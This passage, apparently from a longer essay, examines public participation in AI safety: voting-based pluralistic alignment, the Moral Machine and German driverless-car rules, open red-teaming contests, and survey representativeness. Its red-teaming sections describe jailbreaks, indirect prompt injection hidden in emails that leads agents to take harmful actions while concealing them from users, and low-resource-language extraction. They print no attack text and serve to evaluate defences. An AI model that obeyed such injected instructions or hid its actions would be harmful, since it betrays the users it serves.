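Freedman (2026) argues in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that developers should combine preferences using a rule that others can inspect and adjust, instead of training one scoring model on everyone's pooled preferences. The system first learns a few shared scoring functions from comparisons labeled by rater. It then represents each rater as a set of weights on those functions, which takes far less data than training a separate model for each person. When a user makes a request, the language model drafts several answers, a jury of the raters' weighted scoring functions ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

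Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to those voters' next choices, because language models tend to draft several near-copies of the same answer. Suppose that 60 jurors want a cautious answer and 40 a bold one, but the model has drafted two cautious versions, which get 31 and 29 votes. The bold answer would win a simple count of first choices with 40. Under instant runoff, the version with 29 votes is eliminated and its votes pass to the other cautious version, which wins with 60. A drawback of instant runoff is that an option can occasionally lose because some voters moved it up their rankings. Freedman also ran Copeland's method, which chooses the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, along with the Borda count and a simple count of first choices.

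The experiments used simulated raters with values meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Changing the jury's make-up or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. This supports Freedman's case for an explicit rule, but it also means a developer could get a preferred result by choosing the jurors or the rule. The jurors are only predictions of how people would vote, and they can't ask a question or notice that every draft is dangerous.

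The design lets developers add new jurors as values change, without repeating the expensive first step. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives a reason to make such updates, based on a mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants. In the model, assistants that rely too heavily on outdated information about their users' values can keep those users from adapting when conditions change.

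### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016, was the largest attempt to collect public judgements about a safety-critical AI system. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group of one to five characters, or swerve and kill another group. The 20 types of character included a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

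Visitors judged 13 dilemmas in a session, one of which was entirely random. The other 12 came from about 26 million possible scenes, with two each on sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. These 12 also varied at random in whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether passengers were at risk, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. With so many combinations, the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered without asking about it directly.

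In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Participants had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

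The researchers also grouped 130 countries by their pattern of preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with greater economic inequality tended to show a stronger preference for sparing those of higher status. The worldwide figures average over these differences. Because they pool individual decisions, they depend most on the countries with the most respondents, and the number per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

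Noothigattu and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, proposed using the votes to make the decisions. They used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature of a scene, then averaged the weights to get one model of society. In an emergency, the car would use this model to score the available outcomes and choose the one with the highest score. They proposed this only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

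The team proved that, under their model, all the common voting rules would accept the same outcome. This result follows from an assumption and is not a way around Arrow's theorem. The software averages everyone's preferences into a single model with some random variation around it, which rules out the cycles that can occur in real electorates. The value judgement is now made in the averaging, which can cancel out a minority's strong objection before any vote takes place.

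In tests on the Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same outcome as a slower calculation with individual voter models 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes, and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with the slower calculation, but the tests can't establish that the car would do what the 1.3 million voters want because, as the team acknowledges, nobody knows what they would have chosen in those cases.

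### The German rule

Germany had taken the opposite approach in 2016, when its transport minister appointed a commission of 14 people, led by a former constitutional judge. Its members came from philosophy, law, engineering, the car industry, consumer protection and the church. The Technical University of Munich's interview with one member, *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

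The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules that August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

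The commission and the Moral Machine's visitors agree that human life comes before animal life, but they disagree about age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. They do not claim that governments must follow the public on this.

That is a fair point about politics, but it does not show that the rule is wrong. Rule 9 protects a minimum by excluding some questions from the vote. Old people, homeless people and people with criminal records have the same claim as anyone else not to be run over, but they would lose a vote on it in most of the world.

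### Objections to the Moral Machine and the replies

Critics have questioned whether such dilemmas ever happen. Awad and colleagues reply that nobody can say how often they do, since drivers who die can't report them and survivors may not have noticed them. They also argue that society must agree on a rule beforehand, however rare the dilemmas are. They are right that the software will do something in a rare case, whether anybody planned it or not. But the rarer the dilemmas are, the less a rule for them can contribute to safety. Awad and colleagues also mention a more common problem that the Moral Machine did not cover, which is how a car should divide risk among road users when harm is possible but not inevitable.

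Visitors also knew exactly who would die. A real car might detect a blurred shape that could be a child, and swerving could have several outcomes. Awad and colleagues concede that such certainty was technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that their data lack probabilities and degrees of harm, but attribute at least some of their limitations to this first version rather than to the approach. A later survey could include probabilities, but the car would still have to estimate them correctly in a fraction of a second. In 2017, the German commission found that it was not yet possible to predict a crash's consequences reliably.

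Another objection is that ranking victims has little to do with preventing crashes. The commission's rule 5 requires designers to keep dilemmas from arising, for example through better sensors and brakes, defensive driving, or restricting cars to roads they can handle. Noothigattu and colleagues agree that avoidance comes first. The largest collection of public judgements about driverless cars therefore contains almost nothing about most of the work of making them safe.

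The deepest dispute is over whether a popular decision is a moral one. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad described the experiment's purpose as purely descriptive, yet he and others used its data to propose automated decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that leaving race and ethnicity out of the scenes was itself an ethical choice, so the resulting system does not simply reflect what people value. Noothigattu and colleagues answer that philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles, that a car needs a decision now, and that engineers can add principles later as overriding limits. They also expect much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers to cancel out. Random mistakes do in a large crowd, but a prejudice that most people share, such as a preference for executives over homeless people,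 does not.

Their method seems better suited to a project that some of the team worked on with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The few dozen voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who knew the work, and many answered up to 100 comparisons. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. If the charity sends a delivery to the wrong food pantry, it can also make up for the mistake the next week.

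### Can an aggregate preference be a safety requirement?

Engineers need a requirement they can test. "Spare the young" does not qualify, because a car can't reliably tell ages or predict who will survive, and because the strength of the preference differs by region. A ranking also doesn't specify a failure rate. A manufacturer that knows people prefer fewer deaths still doesn't know how many hours a braking system must run without a fault.

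An aggregate preference can still help set a requirement when the options are lawful and technically possible. In the braking example, a regulator could first exclude every threshold that exposes pedestrians or passengers to more than a fixed level of risk. It could then tell the public the likely injuries under each remaining threshold and let them choose by a rule announced in advance. If each person has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they move from it in either direction, the middle voter's favourite is a sensible choice. The regulator would then turn that threshold into maximum rates of missed pedestrians and needless emergency stops, and testers could check the car against both.

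## Finding faults through open testing

A tester who checks a car against a maximum rate of missed pedestrians knows what counts as a failure. Language models rarely have such a precise requirement, and people can ask them almost anything, so no developer can test every request before release. Developers and public bodies therefore also invite outsiders to look for faults, and reward them with money, points or prestige. These reports make a system safer only if they pass several checks and someone then fixes the faults.

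### Events, bounties and audits by users

A public red-teaming event runs for a limited time and tests a target that the organisers choose. Participants attack the same models on one platform, and judges decide which attempts count. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three such events. They concluded that the events also teach people how AI systems fail, but let the public test only systems that developers have already built.

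A bug bounty has no closing date, which suits a product that changes often, because an update may introduce a fault months after a testing event has closed. The developer publishes a list of the faults it will pay for. Software companies have long paid for security holes this way, but many AI faults are not security holes. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) points to two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing precedents that a language model had invented. These errors harmed clients and courts, though nobody had broken into a system. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety faults.

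Audits by ordinary users begin without an invitation, when people notice something wrong while using a system and post about it. Others then try to reproduce the problem. Singh and colleagues note that users documented surprising and harmful answers on social media after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users can raise faults that a developer would have ruled out of scope, but the developer has not promised to read their posts or act on them.

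### One report from start to finish

The best-documented example of a report's progress comes from DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas. In August 2024, 495 people there tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. One of them worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and described the experience in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. McGregor and colleagues, some of whom were on the judging panel, describe what is evidently the same report from the judges' side.

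The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits, so participants had to find behaviour that contradicted the model card, a document stating what a model is for and how well it performs. CSET gives the example of a claim that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single bad answer would not contradict that claim, but four or more failures in 20 randomly chosen questions would be good evidence against it, because that would happen at most about 1.6% of the time if the claim were true. People hunting for faults don't choose their questions at random, so this calculation doesn't apply to their results, and their successes don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

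The CSET participant noticed that the model card did not cover legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, but got some of it wrong and summarised laws that did not exist. The participant wrote eight test questions, recorded how often each produced false information, and submitted a report.

The platform logged every question and answer, so participants could not show only the failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. In one such case, the judges told the participant that the report was promising but needed 20 different questions. The participant replaced or added 12 and resubmitted it.

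*Judging and payment.* The panel asked whether a flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation, making the easiest checks first to save time. Participants submitted 200 reports in two days. The panel returned most of them at the first check, usually because they showed one example of a known weakness instead of a systematic failure. The legal advice report passed and won the prize for the best single submission. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

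As a fix, the organisers added a warning to the model card that OLMo may give professional advice by accident and does not replace a qualified professional. The warning informed users who read the card but did not change the model's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports.

Reports can fail at each of these steps. If a developer leaves a use out of the documentation, nobody can show a contradiction. From the second day, reports had to be in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean, so a participant could find a real fault and be unable to submit the evidence. Participants may also give up after a rejection. One security engineer nearly did when the panel turned down his single examples. The organisers then introduced a $50 payment for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic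 failures, and he kept going and earned $2,350.

The $50 payments also attracted so many jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that the panel stopped paying for individual ones after the first day. While reviewing the reports, the judges noticed that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than intended. The setup only instructed OLMo to refuse, rather than inserting a fixed refusal. Participants could not see this, but many of their reports reflected it.

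### The main exercises

| Exercise | Participants | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 8 models, 21 tasks | 2,702 accepted submissions out of 6,384 |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | OLMo and its filter | 200 reports, $7,400 in payments |
| US pilot, 2024 | 457 enrolled | 3 models, 3 scenarios | Top scorers became eligible for an in-person round |
| Singapore 2024 | Teams across nine countries | Bias in English and regional languages | Data for new tests |
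| Gray Swan 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 models, 44 scenarios | Over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts |
| Gray Swan 2026 | 464 | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts |

At DEF CON 2023, participants tested models from eight organisations, which Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. They earned points for tasks such as getting a model to invent a law or reveal a hidden credit card number. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Judges accepted about 42% of submissions (the slides give 45.39%, which does not match their own totals). Acceptance rates varied widely by task. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports rates of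 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the next year's event as "less flashy and more procedural".

**The US pilot.** In September and October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online contest open to US residents aged 18 or over. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three scenarios, in which participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant get facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Only the meal planner comes close to a safety-critical use. Testers drawn from the 30 best scorers then met at a security conference, where they tested office software from four suppliers and assessed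 whether a NIST list of AI risks helped them do so. The paper gives the enrolment figure but not the number of faults that people found.

The Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence held a red teaming challenge in late 2024 because most red teaming had concentrated on Western concerns, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024). Participants looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. IMDA held a second multilingual challenge in 2026, targeting a different kind of fault.

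**Gray Swan**, a Pittsburgh company, runs contests on an online platform called the Arena. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, participants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools, trying to make them break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the prize fund was $171,800 and that every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. The 2026 study examined indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer met further conditions, which nearly always included giving the user no hint of what had happened.

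*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates in that contest ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked suppliers to switch off any additional filters. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

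Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, with new scenarios due every week until 2 November. The $300,000 prize fund comes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The rules require a person to direct each AI agent and bar anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. The site also has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests.

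### The many-eyes argument

Open-source programmers have long argued that if enough people look at a program, somebody will spot each of its faults. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. More testers bring more variety.
2. More variety reaches more faults.
3. Judges recognise the valid reports.
4. Developers fix the faults that the reports describe.

If all four conditions hold, opening a test to more people should make the system safer. Extra testers will not help if judges cannot recognise a report or developers ignore it.

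A larger crowd of testers can bring more variety, but it can also just contain more people of the same kind. Austin Carson, one of the DEF CON 2023 organisers, told KQED that people with different backgrounds differ in how they use language and how they think. The original Arena supports his view, since its best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. At DEF CON 2024, however, most submissions tried to get past the safety filter, as one might expect from hackers. McGregor and colleagues suspect that they could judge every submission only because the participants had such similar experience.

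A simple calculation shows how numbers differ from variety. Suppose a fault is so obscure that each tester, working independently, has a 1 in 500 chance of finding it. The chance that at least one person finds it is

with 495 testers: 1 − (499/500)⁴⁹⁵ ≈ 63%

with 2,244 testers: 1 − (499/500)²²⁴⁴ ≈ 99%

Adding testers helps a great deal when each one has some chance of finding a fault. If the fault appears only in Khmer, testers who don't know Khmer have no chance of finding it, however many join.

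Singapore provides direct evidence that more varied testing finds more faults. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) compares attempts to extract protected information in two languages. Participants needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, whereas the first simple question worked in Khmer. IMDA suggests that the model had less training data in Khmer and understood it less well. This is a single comparison, but a test in English alone would have missed the weakness in Khmer. The legal advice report is another good example, because its author looked for a risky use of OLMo while most participants were attacking the filter.

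Participants in open tests do not spread their effort evenly across the possible faults. At DEF CON 2023 they held 2,350 conversations on the hidden credit card task and only 275 on false information about citizens' rights, although bad advice on voting or a criminal defence could do real damage. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and found that crowds with little time tended to stay with the risks that were easiest to demonstrate. Harder ones might not be tested. Organisers can counter this through scope and payment, for example by giving the largest prizes for the first success in a neglected area, but they have to know which areas are neglected.

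Skill is also uneven. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the 2026 results. They identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models, and in four of them a single person had contributed every attack. This weakens the idea that faults come to light because many people are looking. An open contest is still useful, since nobody could have picked the Melbourne lawyer from a list of security experts. Part of its value is in finding the few people who are unusually good at this, whom a developer can then hire or invite back.

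Those people may be getting harder to find. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that testing agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, and he said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep members engaged.

Judges recognise valid reports most easily when the organisers define the harm beforehand. In most of the 2026 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action and a language model scored its final answer. In the 2025 contest, AI systems made the first judgement and participants could appeal to human experts. Automatic judging makes contests of this size possible, but it works only for faults that somebody anticipated.

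Judging reports of unexpected faults requires people with the right knowledge. McGregor and colleagues had legal experts to consult at DEF CON. They recommend that a developer with nobody competent to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. This advice would apply even more strongly to a model that recommends insulin doses. Judges can also read only so many reports, and worthless ones can quickly take up the time they have. Whether a report is valid also depends partly on chance, because a successful attack in the 2026 contest did not always work when the researchers repeated it on the same model.

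The premise that developers fix what people find has the weakest evidence. After the 2026 contest, each participating developer received the successful attacks on its own models, and the British and US government AI institutes received the full data. This gives developers the information they need to fix the faults, but they still have to make the fixes. Feffer and colleagues found that every exercise in their review revealed harmful behaviour, and that none led a developer to withhold the model. Developers often did not say what they had changed, so outsiders could not tell whether they had dealt with the problem or whether a change had reduced harm.

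Some faults also have no simple fix, whereas a programmer can often repair ordinary software by correcting the faulty line. The most widely successful family of attacks in the 2026 contest worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in how language models follow instructions. They recommend limiting what an agent can do and separating untrusted material from its instructions. Only training a model to resist the 63 attacks in that family may leave the underlying weakness in place.

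### Successes and distinct faults

Throughout the 2026 contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The researchers counted successful attacks rather than distinct faults. They removed exact copies of an attack on the same model in the same scenario, but a participant who found an attack that worked could change a few words and score again. The steady rise therefore doesn't show that the models had an endless supply of faults, since many successes could come from the same one.

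To learn whether a contest is still turning up anything new, organisers can group the valid reports by fault and count how many faults appear only once. A formula that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953, and whose basic idea he credited to Alan Turing, then gives an estimate:

chance that the next valid report is new ≈ faults reported exactly once ÷ valid reports

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 valid reports describe a fault that no other report mentions. Then

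300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%

Of the 1,000 reports, 300 describe a fault that nobody else reported, so a report picked at random has a 30% chance of describing a fault absent from the other 999. The next report to arrive should have about the same chance of describing a new fault.

| Invented contest | Valid reports | Faults reported once | Chance that the next report is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
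| B | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

Both contests have the same number of successes, but testers in contest A are still finding new faults, while those in contest B are mostly finding old ones again. The organisers of B would do better to recruit different testers than to keep the contest open. The formula applies only if the next report comes from the same sort of person testing the same system, so organisers cannot use a low figure from an English-speaking crowd to judge how likely testers are to find new faults in Khmer. The formula also does not estimate how many faults remain or how serious they are, and one unreported fault may matter more than a thousand others.

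The result also depends on what the organisers treat as the same fault. The 63 similar attacks could count as one weakness in how models follow instructions, or as 21 faults because they worked in 21 scenarios. A developer planning a repair would probably prefer the first count, and a hospital wanting to know which of its tasks an attacker could disrupt would prefer the second. Organisers should decide how to count faults before they look at the results, since a finer division produces more faults that appear only once and makes the contest look less complete.

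### Experts and automated search

Money that a developer spends on crowd testing could instead go to expert teams or to programs that generate attacks automatically. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowd participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Experts had much more time, and some had access to a model without its safeguards. The experts could examine complicated risks more thoroughly, but whoever picked them also influenced which risks they examined.

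Automated search can try enormous numbers of variations. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) concludes that automation can cover more of the possible risks but that people remain crucial. In July 2026 tests by the nonprofit FAR.AI, automated search alone broke the weaker models cheaply, but expert guidance helped find many more ways into some of them (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

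None of these exercises gave a crowd, an expert team and a search program the same budget and the same model, so they don't show which finds the most faults for the money. The methods seem to suit different work. Automated search is best for finding variations on known faults, and experts are best when recognising a dangerous answer takes specialist knowledge. Crowds have an advantage when the developer doesn't know what to look for or lacks staff who speak the language being tested. NIST adds that contests help keep security tests current, because attackers constantly adapt their methods and a fixed set of test questions becomes outdated.

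Models on the public Arena have their safeguards switched on. Gray Swan sometimes tests models without safeguards, but only in private contests with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. The public therefore has little part in testing what a model could do if its safeguards failed, though such testing matters a great deal in judging the worst case.

### The charge of security theatre

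Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as the answer to every AI risk comes close to security theatre, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what organisers should publish afterwards. A company could therefore truthfully announce that thousands of people had tested its model, even if each had spent half an hour on the easiest faults and the company had changed nothing. But they do not think the practice is useless, and in every case they studied it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

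The organisers of public exercises accept part of the criticism. Kennedy and colleagues cite Feffer's paper and agree that red teaming is no "silver bullet", but they argue that testing inside companies also has faults. The testers may know too much about the system or be too much alike, and they tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of the users'. A public exercise brings in people who know the norms of the place where the system will operate. Working with a public body also gives outsiders some say over what gets tested, and gives smaller firms access to testing they could not afford. Kennedy and colleagues add that the Singapore challenge produced data for new tests, which the government is pursuing. McGregor and colleagues argue that without effective citizen testing, the public become the test subjects for AI systems.

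This is a good argument against leaving all the testing to developers, but a weaker response to the charge of theatre, which is mainly about what happens after the event. The 2024 DEF CON exercise does better on that point because anyone can compare the model card before and after and see the modest changes that the reports led to. Feffer and colleagues propose that organisers state in advance which risks they are testing and what level of risk is acceptable, and afterwards say who is responsible for repairs and how to check that they worked. For the meal planner in the US pilot, that could mean naming the harmful advice it must never give, publishing the developer's response to each accepted report, and inviting the same participants back to test it again after the repair.

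## Who takes part and whom they represent

The organisers of a testing contest can accept anyone who volunteers, as long as somebody finds the faults. Organisers who announce what "the public" wants from an AI system make a bigger claim, because they treat the answers of a few thousand people as the views of millions who did not answer. They usually justify this by calling the participants representative, a word that can mean at least four different things.

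### Four meanings of "representative"

Suppose a city has to decide how readily driverless taxis must brake for a possible pedestrian. It could ask a group that resembles the city's population in age, income and district, or one that resembles the taxis' passengers. It could ask the people who bear the risk, whether or not they ride in the taxis. Or it could recruit people with the full range of viewpoints, so that someone argues for every serious position, even one that few residents hold.

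A woman who walks home along a taxi route every night is at risk from the cars but doesn't use them, so the taxi company's customer survey will miss her. A representative sample of the city will include people like her only in proportion to their numbers. If 3% of residents walk those streets at night, a panel of 100 will have about three of them. The sample will also leave out commuters and tourists, who are at risk but aren't residents, and young children, who can't fill in a questionnaire. A group chosen to cover the full range of viewpoints would probably include the woman's objection, but the city couldn't use it to estimate how many people agree with her.

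Organisers have to say whom participants are meant to represent. Anthropic interviewed users of Claude, while its Polis exercise sought a group that resembled the US population. Neither project chose participants according to the risks they face.

### Why a bigger crowd can be just as wrong

A cook can judge a pot of soup from one spoonful, however big the pot, provided somebody has stirred it. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng uses this comparison to explain why a small random sample can describe a whole country. Volunteers are more like a spoonful from an unstirred pot, and a larger spoon does not help much. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how little it helps with an identity for the gap between the participants' average answer and the whole population's:

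error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much they vary. ρ is the correlation across the population between taking part and giving a certain answer. This correlation is zero if participants and non-participants hold the same views on average. The identity follows from algebra and makes no assumption about how people came to take part, but it does assume that they answer truthfully.

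Take a population the size of the US electorate in 2016, about 231 million, that splits evenly on some proposal. About 1% of people respond, which gives 2.3 million answers. Supporters are slightly less keen to take part, so 0.95% of them respond, compared with 1.05% of opponents. That tiny difference makes ρ about −0.005, and the size of the error is

0.005 × √(0.99 ÷ 0.01) × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

The poll reports 47.5% support instead of 50%. To see how much information the answers contain, Meng asks how large a random sample would have the same typical error:

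effective sample size ≈ (f ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ρ² = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 404

The 2.3 million answers are about as informative as 400 from a random sample. Their true margin of error is about five percentage points, but the usual formula for a random sample would put it below a tenth of a point. Meng warns that larger datasets make people more confident in mistaken conclusions.

Recruiting another 1% of the population with the same correlation would raise the effective sample size only to about 816, while halving the correlation would raise it to about 1,616 with no extra participants. A larger crowd becomes valuable when it approaches the whole population. If 80% of people responded, the same correlation would give an effective sample size of 160,000.

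Meng took the value of 0.005 from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump voters were less likely to respond. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people matched to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The sample still contained too few Trump voters. For estimating Trump's share of the vote, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth at most a random sample of 19 people, and the 88 in Wyoming at most a random sample of 17. The calculation included respondents who did not vote, but the bias persisted when Chooi counted only confirmed voters.

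Both researchers could measure the bias because officials later counted the votes. There will never be such a count of the whole public's views on how a chatbot should discuss suicide. Organisers of an AI consultation also can't work out ρ from the answers alone, because everyone in the data took part. They therefore seldom know how far their results are from the public's views.

Some statisticians think this approach is too hard on big surveys. In 2021, Bradley and colleagues used Meng's framework to argue that two very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination gave more biased estimates, with narrower margins of error, than a much smaller poll. *Big data, big problems* (2021) replied that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that a biased survey may still be good for tracking trends. For AI developers, this means that if the same sort of users volunteer every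 year, a rise in complaints about wrong medical answers probably reflects a real change, even if the number of complaints in any one year isn't representative of the public.

### How raters differ

Self-selection would matter less if people broadly agreed about AI. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which links people's ratings of model answers to information about the raters. The researchers recruited 1,500 paid online workers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023, including samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. All spoke English, and the full group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

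Participants first described what they wanted from an AI system. Each then had up to six conversations with language models on subjects they chose, some about their values or something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people disagreed considerably about the top ten. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation, as some models did well on controversial topics and poorly on everyday ones. Although these models are now obsolete, the differences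 among people may still exist.

In a second analysis, which bears more directly on representation, the researchers simulated small groups of raters, let each group pick its favourite model, and calculated how well that model would suit everybody else. All-male groups tended to choose models that other people liked less. In the US data, compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white raters chose models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white people worse. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting a US participant's top rating when it appeared beside three others.

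Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, returned to the 1,500 descriptions, averaging 40 words each, that participants had written before the conversations. They found that 49% asked for truthfulness. The next most common wish was for a helpful and friendly manner (23%), and 21% wanted the system to keep people safe from danger.

Participants agreed less about truthfulness than it appears. Most of those who mentioned it wrote only words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained what they meant, some wanted the system to present all sides and let them decide, others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group referred to scientific methods such as peer review. Some wanted unpopular claims that they thought other people would censor. A medical chatbot would need a different specification for each of these. One PRISM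 participant asked about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, got factually correct replies, and dismissed them as propaganda.

People disagreed on other points. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Answers also differed between groups. Participants with a postgraduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness than otherwise similar participants, and Latin Americans were about 13 points less likely.

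These percentages are rough, because two people who independently sorted a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present the group differences as ideas for further testing. The 79% who did not mention danger may have taken safety for granted.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether language models could imitate people missing from a sample by predicting the safety ratings of four broad cultural groups. The models struggled to do this, even after training on other examples, and the study recommends collecting ratings from people of varied cultures instead.

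### Quotas, weights and lotteries

Organisers have three main ways of making a group of volunteers resemble a population.

Organisers apply *quotas* during recruitment. They choose some traits, look up each category's share of the population, and reserve that share of the places. If 30% of a city's residents get around mainly on foot, a panel of 100 has 30 places for them, and recruitment for that category stops when those places are full. But the people who fill them are still volunteers, who may be angrier about cars than other walkers.

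*Weighting* works after the answers are in. Each person's answer counts in proportion to

population share of their group ÷ sample share of their group

Suppose walkers make up 30% of the city but only 10% of the people who answered. Each walker then gets a weight of 30 ÷ 10 = 3, and everybody else gets 70 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.78. If 80% of the walkers and 40% of the others want the taxis to brake more readily, the result changes from

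unweighted: 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 40% = 44%

weighted: 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 40% = 52%

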